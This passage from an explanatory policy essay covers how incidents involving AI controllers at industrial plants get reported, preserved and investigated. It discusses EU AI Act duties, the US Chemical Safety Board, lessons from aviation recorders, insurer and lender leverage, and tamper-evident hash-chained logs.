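The AI Act's reporting deadlines run from the day the provider or site owner becomes aware of the incident. Under *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider doesn't have to know why the controller acted, and can send an incomplete report first. Under the *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, the site owner must report if it can't reach the provider. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

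Several kinds of failure would go unreported. The definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires actual harm, so it excludes every case in which the safety system shut the plant down in time. A blackout that hurt nobody and ended the next morning might not count either, because the disruption was reversible. Article 73 also requires providers of infrastructure systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them.

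The penalty for a provider that fails to report a serious incident is also unclear. Article 73, which contains the provider's duty to report, isn't expressly included in the list of breaches that carry the 3% fine, so any fine may depend on national law or on a related breach. The list does include the site owner's duties, among them the duty to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident.

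A case from road transport suggests that losing a permit can matter more than a fine. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road-safety regulator. About three weeks after the crash, California suspended the company's driverless permits, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state almost a year before the company received a federal penalty of $1.5 million.

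### Preserving the evidence

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the controller in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes this as a prohibition on altering the system without informing the authorities. The provider doesn't need their consent, so the rule is weaker than a freeze on changes.

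The wording also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, not scheduled retraining. A site that retrains every night may therefore have replaced the controller 15 times by the time the provider has to report an injury.

Physical evidence usually lasts longer. A tank failure killed 11 workers at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026. Crews were still dismantling the tank and preserving evidence in November, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026).

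American law punishes people who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, and a court can penalise a company that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. The harshest penalties depend on intent, which is hard to show when an automatic process overwrote the data.

A site can solve most of this in software. Whenever the safety system trips, the software could pause retraining and copy the current weights, the controller's memory and the last day's inputs to storage that nobody at the site can alter. Because this would happen on every trip, it would also save evidence from near misses that no law requires the site to report.

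### The AI Office's new powers

In July 2026 the EU gave much stronger powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, such as an agent sold by the developer of its underlying LLM. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office can order such a company to give access to its system, explain it and retain data. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy and seal records, question staff and appoint outside experts.

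A company that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, the maximum is €500,000 a day. The Office can also fine it for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, so the doubt about Article 73 does not apply to those fines.

These are nearly the powers an accident investigator would want, although an order to explain a system can't produce a faithful explanation where none exists. But the European Commission's text of *Article 75* excludes AI in critical infrastructure, along with AI related to products such as lifts and pressure equipment. The national authority would still supervise an LLM agent running a gas plant. The AI Office could supervise one running an oil refinery, but that agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Office would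 have few duties to enforce. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the same limit on the Office's complaints tool, so a household affected by a grid controller would have to complain to a national authority.

If a national authority's investigation stalls because a developer withholds information about its general-purpose model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. It has had powers over the developers of these models since August 2026, including the power to access a model for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

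### An American investigator that cannot fine

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents at any kind of chemical facility, whatever controlled the process. It can enter a site, inspect records and equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses, so it could demand historian data from the site and the controller's weights from a vendor in the United States. If a company refuses, the CSB has to go to court, and the controller's logs could be lost before it gets a ruling. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, resisted subpoenas after the rig's 2010 explosion, and an appeals court did not uphold them until 2014.

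The CSB issues recommendations but no citations or fines. Companies tend to adopt its guidance anyway, according to TribLive. Because the CSB can't penalise them, staff and vendors have less reason to hide mistakes from its investigators. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The neighbour burned in the hypothetical column fire would therefore need separate experts, even if the CSB had already worked out why the controller added steam.

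Capacity is a bigger problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) lists 42 staff and only two of five board seats filled in September 2025. That year, on a budget of $14.4 million, the board sent investigators to six new incidents and finished four reports. A federal hiring freeze kept it from filling posts, including some for technical specialists. The board had cleared its backlog by the end of 2023, but some of those cases dated from 2016. After a delay that long, investigators could replay a controller only if someone had saved its files at the start.

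The CSB's survival has also been in doubt for years. Congress gave it $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year, although the White House had asked to eliminate it in five budget requests, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* contains little more than the President's proposal to give the agency no money. A House committee voted to keep its funding level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). In early December 2026 the agency was running on temporary funding due to expire on the 11th, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Congress has kept funding the CSB so far, but a site owner planning a ten-year archive can't be sure that a federal investigator will ever ask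 for it.

### Why aircraft have recorders that work

Aviation has solved many of these problems. An airliner must carry flight recorders, and a rule specifies which measurements the flight data recorder stores. If a recorder breaks, the airline can keep flying the plane only for a limited time. After an accident, US rules require the airline to preserve the recordings until the NTSB takes custody of or releases them. The NTSB's reports, like the CSB's, are inadmissible in damages suits. The law also restricts publication of cockpit voice recordings, which made pilots more willing to accept being recorded.

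The system still sometimes fails. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder after landing, so its two-hour loop recorded over the event. Congress then required 25-hour recorders.

The United States has never required cars to have event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Carmakers fitted them voluntarily because the airbag computer already held most of the data. The regulator then standardised what the recorders store and required manufacturers to make a reading tool commercially available. Police and insurers can therefore read the data without the manufacturer's help, though they generally need the owner's consent or a court order. The EU made the recorders compulsory in new cars.

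| | Airliners | US cars | US chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder compulsory? | Yes | No, but nearly all have one | No, though most have a historian |
| Contents fixed by rule? | Yes | Yes, if fitted | No |
| Readable without the maker? | Yes | Yes, with a commercial tool | Often not, for a learned controller |
| Standing federal duty to preserve the data after an accident? | Yes | No | No |
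| Investigators' conclusions kept out of damages suits? | Yes | Only in the few crashes the NTSB investigates | Yes, for CSB findings |

Process plants already have the legal protection for investigators, and recording would cost them little. They have no duty to preserve the records and no common tool for reading them. Two columns rarely have the same sensors, so a rule couldn't list the inputs one by one, as aviation rules do. It could instead require each site to store everything its controller reads and to pass a replay test.

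Enforcement also depends on politics. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, a 2026 letter to Congress, thanks the administration for its "steadfast support". In the same year, the White House proposed abolishing the CSB. This difference may be partly because almost every member of Congress flies, while few live beside a refinery.

### Insurers, customers and lenders

Insurers have enforced industrial safety for longer than most regulators have. Hartford Steam Boiler began insuring and inspecting American boilers in 1866, and many US states still accept inspections by insurers' qualified staff as meeting their legal requirements. An insurer could likewise make cover for an AI controller depend on an annual replay test.

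A cyber insurance case shows how an insurer can enforce such a condition. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy because the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer might likewise sue to cancel the policy of a site that falsely stated it kept its controller's old versions.

Insurers have their own reason to want the records. An insurer that pays for a wrecked column can usually pursue the vendor in the owner's place, and a replay might show that the controller was at fault. This incentive is weaker if the owner's contract caps the vendor's liability. Insurers also have less influence over large oil companies, which often insure themselves. No public evidence shows that an insurer has yet required decision records for a learned plant controller.

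**Customers** can write replay rights, notice of updates and access to weights into a purchase contract. The city of Amsterdam has developed standard terms that require suppliers of algorithms to explain them and allow audits. Under the CIP-013 standard, North American utilities must have a process for addressing security risks when they buy certain grid systems, including how vendors will report incidents and how to verify software. But the standard does not cover contract terms, so a utility can comply even if the vendor refuses the terms it requests. Small sites have little bargaining power, and an audit right helps only if the customer uses it.

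**Lenders** have the most influence over new plants. Under the Equator Principles, which more than 100 banks have adopted, borrowers for large projects accept environmental and social conditions, and independent consultants check the riskier projects. A bank could add the replay test to those checks, but they wouldn't cover a steam optimiser that the owner of an existing refinery buys from its ordinary budget.

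### Four hard cases

**The model runs on a server abroad.** The AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU, and to those whose system's output is used there. An authority can ban the product from the market, but it can't seal a server in another country, and the AI Office has no right to enter premises outside the EU. The site owner is easier to reach, so a permit could allow a hosted controller only if a trustee in the site's country holds a copy of every version.

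Depositing the weights with a trustee would work for a small policy network, but an LLM developer is unlikely to hand over its most valuable weights. The site could instead ask the developer to promise to keep old versions. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The contract would also need to require the developer to run the old versions for an investigator, because a promise to preserve weights doesn't cover that.

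**The vendor claims secrecy.** The AI Act requires authorities to keep the evidence they obtain confidential, so a trade secret doesn't justify refusing to provide it. A vendor can still cause delay by sending thousands of pages, because the authority must find other evidence insufficient before it can demand source code. A supervised replay on the vendor's premises avoids most of this dispute, as long as the site received the controller file's fingerprint before the accident and can use it to check that the vendor is running the right version.

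**The company can edit its own logs.** Each new record can include a code calculated from the record and the code before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

Here r is the new record, h the code and H the kind of function used to fingerprint files. If someone later changes the recorded 03:10 steam setpoint from 11.2 to 10.2, every subsequent code changes. The company could recalculate those codes, so every hour it must also send the latest one to an outsider, such as its insurer or regulator. A year of these 32-byte codes takes up about 280 kilobytes and reveals nothing about the process. The company could then rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection.

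This can't detect a log that was false when the company wrote it. Investigators would have to compare the log with records from other equipment, such as the safety system and the steam meter. A company could falsify those too, but it would have to make them all consistent with the physics of the column.

**The inspectors don't know machine learning.** They can run the replay test without it, since the test mostly involves choosing times and comparing numbers. Judging whether a reward was reasonable or a simulator realistic takes more skill. Few agencies could afford a specialist for the handful of learned controllers they oversee, so several could share a team, or hire outside experts as the AI Office may. Many qualified experts work for vendors, so an agency that hires them should have them publish the inputs they tested and the outputs they got. Another expert could then repeat the work.
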